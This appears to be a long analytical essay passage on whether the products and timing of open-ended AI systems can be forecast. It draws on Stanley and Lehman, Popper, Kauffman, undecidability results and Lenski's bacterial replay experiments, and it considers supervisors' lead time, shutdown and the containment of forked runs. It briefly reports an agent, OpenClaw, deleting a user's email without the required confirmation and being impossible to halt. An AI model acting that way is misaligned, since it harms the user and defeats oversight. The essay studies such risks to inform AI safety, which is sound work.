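*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general coding agent of the same name, which takes similar precautions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only correct, highly ranked programs to its archive, but it balances performance against diversity in features such as length and complexity. One technique, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, so a program can survive without being the best overall. Designers of goal-directed systems have adopted part of Stanley and Lehman's advice while keeping the goal.

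Specifying the goal can also take work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They knew which problem they wanted to solve but had to search for a score that would guide the program to a solution.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) judged the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted and its contribution to mathematics not unusually great. AI systems have since solved much more prominent problems. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample came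 from work with Anthropic's Fable model, and Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

These goals were ambitious, and mathematicians had stated them decades before AI systems reached them. The results also count against the expectation that networks trained by gradient descent will be clumsy at the frontier of knowledge, although they don't show how orderly the networks are internally.

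Defenders of the argument can reply that the stepping stones were already in place. The models had learned from a large mathematical literature, written mostly by people working on other problems. On this reading, generations of mathematicians did the undirected part of the search, and the AI systems only had to take the last step, which is consistent with the argument.

Research on smaller systems gives this some support. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four programs similar to AlphaEvolve. The best program at the end of a run was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks, and four on programming contests. The researchers also took programs from the middle of 15 mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases, the adjusted program matched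 or beat the best score of the whole run. So these systems often reached their results in few steps, and much of the later work was tuning. But each run had only 100 rounds, and the tasks were far easier than the Erdős problem, so the finding may not apply to the 2026 results.

The defenders' reply rules nothing out if they can say after any success that the goal was only one step away. Researchers could test the reply by training a model only on mathematics published before some earlier date. If the stepping stones are in the later literature, the model should fail on the problem until researchers give it the key results. If the model can build a long chain of steps toward a goal by itself, it should rediscover some of those results on the way.

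The full record of a successful run would also help, because it would show how many intermediate ideas the system had to invent and whether any of them seemed irrelevant at first. Mathematicians could list in advance the open problems they think still lack their stepping stones. If AI systems then solved those problems as readily as other open problems, that would be strong evidence against the defenders' reading.

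### Planned projects and hidden objectives

The Apollo programme poses a similar problem for the book. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. Some stepping stones were already in place, since rockets had put satellites and people into space, but the engineers still had to develop much that didn't exist, including a lunar lander. They could do so because they understood the physics well enough to divide the goal into parts and work out what each part had to do. People can plan through a long chain of missing steps if they can identify the steps in advance, as the researchers who chose Avida's intermediate rewards did on a much smaller scale.

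A different criticism is that a search for whatever is interesting has an objective hidden in the judgement of what counts as interesting. This is partly right. Novelty search depends on a researcher's choice of which behaviours to compare, and the agents in the Picbreeder replication strongly favoured soda cans. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry beautiful, which may have steered Picbreeder's users toward well-organised networks. But preferring symmetry in the next picture is different from trying to produce a skull. Stanley and Lehman's argument concerns fixed descriptions of the final result, so it is compatible with every search having some standard for choosing the next step. The quality of an "undirected" search therefore depends heavily on that standard.

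### The version that survives

People and AI systems have both reached ambitious goals that they set in advance, so the broad claim that aiming at such a goal is self-defeating is wrong. But a search that keeps only the candidates closest to its goal is still likely to fail when several necessary steps are missing and nobody understands the domain well enough to identify them or to write a score that guides the search through them. The deceptive maze and the attempt to evolve the Skull both met these conditions. Many current AI systems avoid them because they start from a lot of human knowledge, keep a varied archive or work on problems where a program can check the answer.

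The narrower claim is in one way more worrying for safety than the broad one. If aiming at ambitious capabilities never worked, dangerous ones could arise only by accident. Under the narrower claim, an open-ended system may still produce a dangerous capability by accident, but someone who wants one may also be able to aim for it successfully once the stepping stones exist. An open-ended run that someone starts with harmless intentions could supply those stepping stones.

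## Does "cannot be planned" mean "cannot be forecast"?

A supervisor who watches an open-ended run does not have to find the route to a dangerous capability. It is enough to see the capability coming, or to notice it soon after it arrives. Stanley and Lehman's argument is about finding routes, but it is easy to hear in it that nobody can foresee what an open-ended system will produce. That reading runs four claims together:

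1. Nobody can choose the path, meaning the stepping stones that lead to a given result.
2. Nobody can name the product, meaning describe a future artifact before it exists.
3. Nobody can predict the timing, meaning when a given type of capability will arrive.
4. Nobody can recognise the capability once it is there.

Any of these can hold without the others. Mathematicians could state the Jacobian conjecture long before anyone found the route to a counterexample. A flu specialist can expect a new strain within a few years without being able to predict its genome.

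The stepping-stone argument directly supports only the claim about paths, and only where several steps are missing and nobody understands the domain well. It supports the claim about products less well. Stanley was not trying to breed a car on Picbreeder, but someone who had listed the things people like to draw would probably have included cars. The argument contains no rates or dates, and if anything it suggests a rough forecast of timing, since a capability that lacks many of its stepping stones is unlikely to arrive soon.

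The argument depends on the opposite of the fourth claim, which is about recognition. An archive of interesting things is useful only if someone can tell what is interesting, and Picbreeder's users could recognise a car when one appeared. Hughes and colleagues include the same idea in their definition of open-endedness, which they present as a formal version of researcher Lisa Soros's remark that observers will be surprised "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". But Picbreeder's users could not foresee that an alien face would lead to a car. Supervisors may likewise recognise a dangerous capability when it appears but miss every step toward it.

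### Is unpredictability part of the definition?

Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is built into open-endedness. Under the novelty condition, there is always a later artifact that an observer who has stopped learning will find harder to predict. If a lower error means a higher predicted probability, as they assume, there will always be future artifacts to which the observer gives a lower probability on average. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, some benign and others useful for making dangerous biological agents. They argue that it is hard to foresee at the start which discoveries will come later.

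The novelty condition is too weak to support this conclusion. It guarantees that an artifact that is harder to predict will eventually appear, but the run may end first. The increase in difficulty may also be small, since prediction errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on satisfy the condition forever without reaching 2. An artifact that is harder to predict is also not necessarily more harmful, since a system that draws ever stranger pictures would meet the condition too. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they discuss alignment, noting that novelty and learnability alone do not determine whether an artifact fits human values.

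This argument also assumes an observer who has stopped watching, whereas under the learnability condition, continued watching improves prediction. Hughes and colleagues describe this in the DeepMind agent AdA. Its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from at the time, so its skills built up in an order a person could follow. The definition therefore allows short-range foresight.

It does not guarantee short-range foresight, though, as two invented systems show. In one, the average error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts is

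$$\ell(t,T)=T-t$$

This grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$, so the system is both novel and learnable. The next artifact always has an error of 1, however long the run has lasted. In the other system, the average error is

$$\ell(t,T)=2T-t$$

This system is also novel and learnable, but the error for the next artifact is now $T+1$, which is 11 for artifact 10 and 101 for artifact 100. An attentive observer can keep up with the first system but falls steadily behind this one, even though both are open-ended by the same definition. We would have to measure a real system to know which of the two it more closely resembles.

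There is also a mistake in the step from error to probability. Sheth and colleagues mention cross-entropy as a measure for which their assumption holds. For a single prediction, this is the log-loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. A lower $p$ always means a higher loss in a single case, but the same is not true of averages. Suppose the observer predicts two artifacts, and chance affects how each prediction turns out:

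| | Probability given to what happened | Average log-loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier artifact | 0.5 every time | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Later artifact | 0.999 six times in ten, 0.01 four times in ten | 1.84 | 0.60 |

For the later artifact, the average loss is $0.6\times0.001+0.4\times4.605$, or about 1.84, and the average probability is $0.6\times0.999+0.4\times0.01$, or about 0.60. Both are higher than for the earlier artifact, so the inference fails. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the plain average of the probabilities does.

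Sheth and colleagues could easily fix the mistake by using the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is $e$ raised to minus the average loss. The later artifact would then score 0.16 against the earlier one's 0.50, and their inequality would hold. But this version only restates the novelty condition in terms of probability, so it has the same gaps. The example also doesn't show that the later artifact is safer, because an observer who is almost certain and then badly wrong four times in ten may be in a worse position than one who admits to guessing.

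Their practical examples also mix the four claims. In one, an autonomous agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's email after its software condensed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The user could not halt it remotely. Anyone could have listed deleted email among the possible harms, even if nobody foresaw when it would happen. The incident is better evidence that agents are hard to stop than that their possible actions are hard to name.

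Sheth and colleagues point out that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. This shows that the search was long, but to show that its length was unpredictable, one would have to repeat it and find that the number of iterations varied widely. Sheth and colleagues also propose building systems that extrapolate an open-ended run and assess the risks ahead, so they do not treat prediction as hopeless.

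### Lead time

A forecast is useful to a supervisor if it leaves time to act. Lead time is how long before a capability appears someone can predict or detect it well enough to act. If the capability appears at time $c$, a usable warning comes at time $s$ and a response takes $r$, the warning is early enough only if

$$c-s>r$$

The condition "well enough to act" matters because an alarm that never stops ringing comes before every disaster but gives nobody a reason to halt one run and let another continue.

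Lead time depends on how fast the system runs as well as how good the forecast is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an observer can predict reliably 20 artifacts ahead, that the system produces one artifact an hour and that a safe shutdown takes three hours. The observer has 20 hours of warning. If faster hardware lets the system produce ten artifacts an hour, the same forecast gives only two hours, one less than the shutdown needs.

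The two invented systems above differ sharply on this measure. Suppose a supervisor can act on a prediction only if its error is 5 or less. With an error of $T-t$, the supervisor can always use predictions up to five artifacts ahead. With an error of $2T-t$, the supervisor can use predictions up to two artifacts ahead after the first artifact, one ahead after the third, and none after the fifth.

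Lead time also shows which of the four claims should worry a supervisor. Being unable to choose the path does no harm if other signs reveal where a run is heading. Being unable to name the exact product does little harm if a rough description is enough to justify stopping. Unpredictable timing is more serious because it can eliminate the lead time. If people can recognise a capability only once it has arrived, there is no lead time. It is then too late to prevent the capability, though they may still be able to prevent harm if the system cannot use it immediately.

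### Popper on future knowledge

Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that certain kinds of prediction are impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories that claim to foretell the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for the claim about knowledge, which is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

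Popper accepted that this short version was not a logical proof, and he separately developed a proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

Popper's argument supports the claim that nobody can name the product, but only if the product is an idea that nobody has had yet. This condition excludes many cases. A teacher can often predict what a student will work out next, because the teacher already knows it. Similarly, if an AI agent learns a kind of computer attack that security experts have understood for years, the skill is new to the agent but not to its supervisors. For attacks that no one has thought of, the argument rules out stating the discovery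 in advance, but it does not rule out predicting that someone will make one. A person can expect a conjecture to be proved within ten years without knowing how the proof will go.

Popper also allowed conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". In the 1957 preface, Popper wrote that the argument was compatible with testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The argument was against unconditional long-range prophecy, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. An open-ended run may be isolated if its operators cut it off from the outside world, but it is not stationary and does not repeat itself. On Popper's view, then, a supervisor could reasonably predict that agents will learn to exploit a certain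 weakness if they get certain tools and practice, but a description of what the same agents will be able to do in five years would have much less support.

Popper was also suspicious of extrapolation, because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The Encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Hudelson argued in reply, in 1980, that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible. Even without such laws, a forecaster can use a trend, as long as the forecast includes the chance that the trend will change.

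### Kauffman on possibilities that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues go further than Popper and argue that we cannot even list the possible outcomes of biological evolution in advance. They call such a system unprestatable. A die roll is unpredictable but prestatable, because we can list the six possible results before the throw.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that the course of evolution does not follow from any law. A physicist first decides which quantities matter, such as position and momentum, and then writes equations for how they change. In evolution, the quantities that matter keep changing, because organisms find new uses for old parts. They argue that the uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. Biologists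 can tell which feature mattered only after natural selection has acted, so they cannot write equations of motion for the whole of evolution.

*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) gives the example of someone who sees an engine block used as a paperweight and cannot deduce from this that it can also crack open coconuts. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, discuss the same distinction for generative AI, where people sometimes treat the limits on predicting a model's output as a sign of creativity.

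This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and a critic can reply that a complete physical description of the engine block and the coconut would be enough to determine whether one can crack the other, even if nobody would think to ask. Related writings vary in how much they claim. *Biocosmology* (2022) says that deterministic laws for growing biological complexity are "at the very least" a pragmatic impossibility, and that some go further and call them impossible in principle. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes evolutionary innovations as "typically" unprestatable, which leaves room for exceptions.

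Even if Kauffman and colleagues are right that nobody can list everything an engine block could do, anyone can test whether it breaks a window. A supervisor usually starts from a harm, such as breaking into a bank's computers, and asks whether the latest agent can cause it. That is a yes-or-no question, whatever else the agent can do. Biologists also narrow their questions when they study a limited set of variants. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability* (2011) observes that current evolutionary theory mostly covers a relatively small part of the space of possible genotypes. The method's weakness is that a supervisor can only ask about harms that someone has thought of.

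Numbers are another thing that people can forecast without a full list. Kauffman's line of work includes a simple model of innovation called the theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, in which new objects come from combinations of existing ones. *The TAP equation* (2022) studies an equation that counts the objects step by step. At each step, a fixed share of the existing objects disappears, while some share of the possible pairs, triples and larger combinations yields something new. In the simplest case, nothing disappears and only pairs count, so $n$ objects become

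$$n+a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of pairs that works. Suppose that one pair in five works. Ten objects make 45 pairs, so nine new objects appear and the total is 19. The next step brings it to about 53. Nobody has to know what any of the objects is.

Researchers have applied the equation to economic growth, the variety of manufactured goods and the family tree of US patents. But the equation allows growth much faster than exponential, so a small error in the estimated shares can soon make a forecast badly wrong. A supervisor also can't tell from a count of new objects which of them are dangerous.

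### What undecidability rules out

Computer science has stricter results, the best known being that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will stop (the halting problem). Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use related methods to argue that open-ended evolution must be undecidable in a similar way.

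They model an organism or a population as a deterministic system that passes through states $M_0, M_1, M_2$ and so on. The observer knows the starting state and the rules completely. A state $M_t$ counts as adapted to an environment $E$ if

$$K(E\mid M_t)\le\epsilon$$

where $K(E\mid M_t)$ is the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct the environment from that state. So an adapted state contains most of the information needed to describe its surroundings. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call the evolution strongly open-ended if complexity keeps rising and never falls back far. They measure complexity in three ways, all of which count random strings as simple.

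They prove that if such a system becomes adapted infinitely many times, no program can compute all the times at which it does so. Any given program can settle only a limited number of cases.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the adaptation times. Then a fixed set of instructions could produce every adapted state by finding the time of the $i$-th adaptation and running the system until then. Only the number $i$ would change from one state to the next. Infinitely many values of $i$ have no pattern, and patternless information adds almost nothing to complexity under any of the three measures. The complexity of those states would therefore grow too slowly for the system to be strongly open-ended.

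The theorem is directly about timing, but it also rules out a perfect general test for whether a state is adapted. With such a test, someone could run the system, check the state at every step and record the times at which it was adapted.

However, the theorem applies only to systems with infinitely many possible states. It covers three measures of complexity, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to others. They note that a known way of generating complex strings seems to conflict with the conjecture. Their one example of a strongly open-ended system is uncomputable, because running it would require solving the halting problem. The paper gives no example of an ordinary program that meets its conditions, so it is hard to say what the theorem implies for actual AI systems.

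Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, offers a simpler model meant to make Kauffman's claim precise. The model has an endless row of hidden switches, each set to 0 or 1, and a single visible display. At each step, a controller may choose a switch and copy its value to the display. To predict the display over the next few steps, an observer needs to know only the switches that the controller will choose. Every variable that could ever matter is listed from the beginning.

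If the controller goes through the switches in order, anyone can say when each one will matter. But if the controller's choices depend on a computation that can simulate any other, deciding whether a given switch will ever matter is equivalent to the halting problem. Even with a complete list of the switches, no method can determine for every switch whether it will matter, let alone when.

Palessandro also shows that both difficulties disappear in a finite deterministic system. The number of possible descriptions is limited and the system must eventually repeat itself, so an exhaustive search would resolve both. AI systems run on finite computers, but the search would usually be infeasible in practice, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

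In the infinite model, it is undecidable whether a switch will ever matter. But a computer can determine whether it will matter within the next thousand steps, if only by running the model for that long. Safety decisions depend mostly on bounded questions like this one. However, if the calculation takes as long as the run, the supervisor gets no advance warning. To get one, the supervisor must find a shortcut, run a copy faster than the original, or delay the original while a copy runs ahead.

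The theorems also do not rule out forecasts that may be wrong. In the Avida experiment, nobody could have said which populations would evolve the hardest function or by what route, but nearly half evolved it when every function earned a reward. A researcher starting a new batch under the same rules could reasonably expect a similar share to succeed. That forecast is possible because there were many comparable runs to count, whereas the supervisor of a new and expensive AI system may have only one.

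## What stays the same when an open-ended process is run again?

The most direct way to test whether an open-ended process is predictable is to run it again and compare the results. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined doing this with life on Earth by rewinding the "tape of life" to the distant past and letting it play again. Gould doubted that anything like humans would reappear, even in a million replays. In a passage quoted in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, Gould calls the final result contingent on "everything that came before".

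Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, took the opposite view, arguing that only a few designs work well and that natural selection keeps producing them. One example in his *Evolution* (2010) is the rotating motor that many microbes swim with, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea. If he is right, an observer might be able to predict which designs will evolve without knowing the steps that lead to them.

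Biologists have since performed the experiment that Gould thought nobody could perform, though on a small scale and mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 such studies and points out that Gould had described two different experiments. One restarts evolution from exactly the same state, so only chance can make the outcomes differ. The other changes some detail at the start, which shows how much the outcome depends on earlier history.

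In the studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, populations that evolved under the same conditions usually ended up with similar fitness. Their traits were less alike, and their genes differed most. The survey covered studies chosen for variety and wasn't a formal meta-analysis, so it can't show how often evolution repeats itself in general.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida experiment on complex functions, started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows back to full size in about 6.6 generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations. The cells survive, so researchers can revive an ancestor and let it evolve again. By 2020 the populations had passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic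 evolution of Escherichia coli*.

In all twelve populations, the cells became larger, grew faster and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes mutated in all twelve, though the exact mutations rarely matched.

Average fitness was regular enough to forecast. Fitness here means a population's growth rate in direct competition, divided by that of a reference strain. In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two curves for fitness relative to the ancestor, $w$, after $t$ generations. One levels off at a ceiling, while the other, a power law, keeps rising ever more slowly. Their best fits to 50,000 generations of data were

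$$w_{\text{ceiling}}=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{power}}=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}$$

The first curve can never exceed about 1.70. Both curves fit the existing data well. But when Wiser and colleagues fitted them to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the rest, while the first curve predicted too little improvement.

The researchers already had the later data when they ran that test. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran a harder test in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, adding 10,000 new generations and more than 1,100 new competitions.

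| Gain in average fitness | Generations 40,000–50,000 | Generations 50,000–60,000 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Power law | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Curve with a ceiling | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Only the second column of gains is strictly a forecast, because Wiser and colleagues had fitted both curves to data up to 50,000 generations. The power law came much closer than the ceiling curve, and chance could explain its remaining error in that column (p = 0.08). Over the whole period, it underestimated the gain by a small but statistically significant amount. Curves for individual populations also predicted fitness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and measured values at 60,000 generations.

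However, these measurements by Lenski and colleagues cover only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard competition no longer worked on the other three. The best evidence for a smooth trend therefore excludes the population that had changed most, whose change was the biggest surprise of the experiment.

### The population that fed on citrate

The medium contains glucose, the bacteria's intended food, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists have long used this inability to help define the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations fed on citrate, even though each had gone through billions of mutations.

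*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes an accidental replay. In January 2003, one flask of *E. coli* turned unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and this time tests showed that the *E. coli* were growing on citrate. The replay was a short one, because the frozen sample already contained some citrate users.

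Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested frozen samples from earlier generations to find when the ability to use citrate first appeared. They found no citrate users at generation 31,000, but about 0.5 percent of cells could use it at 31,500. The share rose to 19 percent at generation 32,500 and then fell to about 1 percent at 33,000, probably because other cells had become better at competing for glucose. Citrate users took over only after further mutations made them more efficient. The population went through 6.6 generations a day, so the ability had existed for about seven months of growth before it made the flask cloudy.

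The long wait had two possible explanations. Citrate use might require one extremely rare mutation, which could happen at any time, or it might require a mutation that works only after certain earlier ones. Replays can show which is more likely. If the first explanation is right, ancestors from every period should be equally likely to evolve the ability, but if the second is right, later ancestors should be more likely to.

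Blount and colleagues ran three replay experiments. In the first, they let revived clones evolve in flasks for up to about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread very large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the only food and waited for weeks.

| Replay experiment | Replays from before generation 20,000 | Produced citrate users | Replays from generation 20,000 or later | Produced citrate users |
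|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Plates, 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Plates, 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Total | 852 | 0 | 2,360 | 17 |

The split at generation 20,000 is visible only in hindsight, so Blount and colleagues didn't use it in their statistical test. They tested whether the successful clones came from later generations than expected if all clones were equally likely to succeed. The largest experiment was inconclusive by itself (p = 0.08), but the three experiments together gave strong evidence that later clones were more likely to succeed (p < 0.0001).

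So by generation 20,000, more than 11,000 generations before the first known citrate user, some earlier mutation had made the bacteria more likely to evolve citrate use. It had no other known effect, and it did not raise the general mutation rate. Someone who tested the bacteria's abilities at generation 20,000 would have found nothing unusual. Even with this mutation, citrate use evolved very rarely, at a rate of less than one per trillion cells per generation.

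Blount later sequenced the genomes of 29 clones. The ability arose when a duplication put the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen, and at least two earlier mutations had probably prepared the way. Competition also seems to have delayed it. According to the 2018 review, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but the population was then adapting to glucose so quickly that its other members would have outcompeted any early citrate user. After 30 years, the ability had evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

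Another replay in the review shows that a current score can be misleading. Woods and colleagues revived clones from two rival lineages in a different population. The lineage that eventually won was less fit at that point, but replays showed that it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations, so its victory was not just luck. Replays could therefore have identified the eventual winner when a fitness ranking would have picked the other lineage.

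### Chance, history and adaptation

Travisano and colleagues combined Gould's two experiments in 1995. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. This design allows researchers to divide an outcome into three parts. If $y_{ij}$ is the final fitness of the $j$-th population started from clone $i$, then

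$$y_{ij}=m+A+H_i+C_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the average starting fitness, and $A$, which measures adaptation, is the average change. $H_i$, which measures history, is how far the populations from clone $i$ end up, on average, from the overall average. $C_{ij}$, which measures chance, is how far one population ends up from the others with the same ancestor.

In an invented example, average fitness starts at 1.0. Three populations from one clone end at 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and three from another end at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The overall average rises to 1.3, so adaptation contributed 0.3. The clones' averages are 1.4 and 1.2, so history accounts for a difference of 0.1 above and below the overall average. Chance accounts for the remaining differences of up to 0.1 between each population and its clone's average. With real data, researchers also have to allow for chance differences between the clones' averages.

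In the actual experiment, the clones differed greatly in how well they first grew on maltose, but their descendants' fitness quickly converged as adaptation largely erased the effect of history on it. Blount and colleagues report in the review that history often leaves traces in the genes in similar experiments, and that populations converge less when they have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

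Researchers have also studied these influences in digital evolution, with Taylor and Hallam examining contingency in 1998 and Wagenaar and Adami examining chance, history and adaptation in 2004. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) reports a test in Avida that used four different patterns for how often mutations introduced each of the 28 instructions. The evolved programs still had a similar overall mix of instructions, rich in those needed for the rewarded calculations, although chance and history also affected the mix.

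Wiser (2015) found that fitness in Avida follows the same kind of power law as in the bacteria, in both Avida's simplest and most complex environments. This suggests that the slowing rise in fitness doesn't depend on the details of bacterial biology. Specific inventions were less regular than fitness in Avida too, since only some populations evolved its hardest logic function.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

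In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of agents that write notes for themselves. After each web-browsing task, the agent adds to a memory that it consults on later tasks, much like a skill library. They tested two published methods. Agent Workflow Memory stores routines from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures. In the main experiments, the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and ran three times in each setting, with the same tasks in the same order.

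Even without a memory, an agent's success rate varied from run to run. On 180 tasks involving the coding site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without a memory and 7.8 with the memory method ReasoningBank. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, the spread between runs was wider with memory in 17 of 24 cases, narrower in five and the same in two. Ye and colleagues attribute the wider spread to early luck affecting what the agent writes down, which then affects how it handles later tasks.

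Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the spread would have risen by chance in about half of the cases even if memory made no difference. The study compared both methods with the same memory-free runs, so the 24 cases aren't independent. It therefore gives some evidence that memory amplifies the effect of luck, but doesn't establish by how much.

Task order had a clearer effect. The usual order of the WebArena benchmark, a set of 812 web tasks, happens to run roughly from easy to hard. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 percent, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than it did with no memory. Its notes sometimes recommended programming interfaces that it couldn't use because it could only operate a browser. Clearer instructions and better feedback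 recovered 31 percent of the loss.

In Travisano's terms, the order of tasks is part of an agent's history, and here its effect was larger than the average improvement. But these agents worked through fixed lists of tasks instead of inventing their own, so they were not fully open-ended. The study also compared success rates, which can't show whether different runs produced the same skills.

Earle and colleagues' AI version of Picbreeder is closer to an open-ended run. Several runs separately filled with soda cans, so a very specific product can recur. One likely reason is that the same model, with the same preferences, made the choices in every run.

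### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a way to measure this directly in open-ended AI. A researcher would run a system for a fixed time, save its state and fork it into several copies that differ only in their random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's chance events). The distance between the copies later on would show how much was still undecided at the fork. Forking the same run at several points, much as Lenski's team restarted evolution from bacteria frozen at different times, could show when a particular outcome became more likely.

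A fork could thus reveal a hidden step that no test of current abilities would find, but detecting a rare capability takes many copies. If each copy has a probability $p$ of developing the capability, the chance that $n$ copies all fail to show it is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5 percent only when $n$ reaches about $3/p$. So if 100 copies are all harmless, the true risk per copy could still be as high as 3 percent. In the largest citrate experiment, 8 of 2,000 replays from generation 20,000 or later succeeded (0.4 percent). At that rate, a researcher would need about 750 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

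If a forked copy shows a dangerous capability, that capability already exists, so the copies would need at least as much containment as the original. Each copy also has to run as far ahead as the supervisor wants to see, which takes a lot of compute for a large AI system.

When Ecoffet and colleagues made the proposal in 2020, they wrote that earlier digital experiments had not covered safety or used recent open-ended algorithms. The newer agent experiments don't fill this gap. Ye and colleagues used three runs per setting and Earle and colleagues used six, and both started every run from the beginning, so neither can show when the runs' possible outcomes diverged. By comparison, the citrate study used 3,212 replays to explain one innovation.

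### Which features came back

Rates and broad types of change recurred most reliably. Fitness rose along similar curves, cells grew larger, and digital organisms settled on a similar mix of instructions. Which innovations appeared, and when, varied much more. Even in the four flask replays that produced citrate users, the ability took between 750 and 3,700 generations to appear.

The soda cans are an exception, but they fit the biological evidence that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways. Many AI agents share one of a few underlying models, which may make their runs more alike than those of unrelated systems. If so, a skill that appears in one run is a useful warning about others built on the same model. Runs that lack a skill are much weaker evidence about whether another run will be the first to develop it. Someone who had watched only the other eleven bacterial populations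 could have forecast the twelfth's average fitness very accurately, but would have had no reason to expect it to start feeding on citrate.

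## Can overall AI progress be forecast when single discoveries cannot?

Lenski's team could forecast the average fitness of its bacteria thousands of generations ahead, but not the appearance of citrate use. The counterpart in AI is an aggregate trend, which is how a total or average, such as a combined score on many tests, changes over time. This trend can be regular even if every discovery behind it is a surprise, because the surprises partly cancel out in a large total.

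### A steady total and a rare event

Suppose an open-ended system tries 10,000 variations a month and keeps each one with a probability of 0.2 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Nobody can say which variations will pass, but on average 2,000 will. If the trials are independent, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.2\times0.8}=40$$

so in about 19 months out of 20 the system will add between 1,920 and 2,080 new artifacts. An observer can forecast the total to within 4 percent without understanding a single artifact.

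Now suppose that one new artifact in 100,000 is dangerous. The system produces 24,000 artifacts a year, so it produces 0.24 dangerous ones on average, and the chance of at least one within the year is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{24{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.24}\approx 0.21$$

or 21 percent. If the dangerous fraction is ten times higher, at one in 10,000, the chance is 91 percent.

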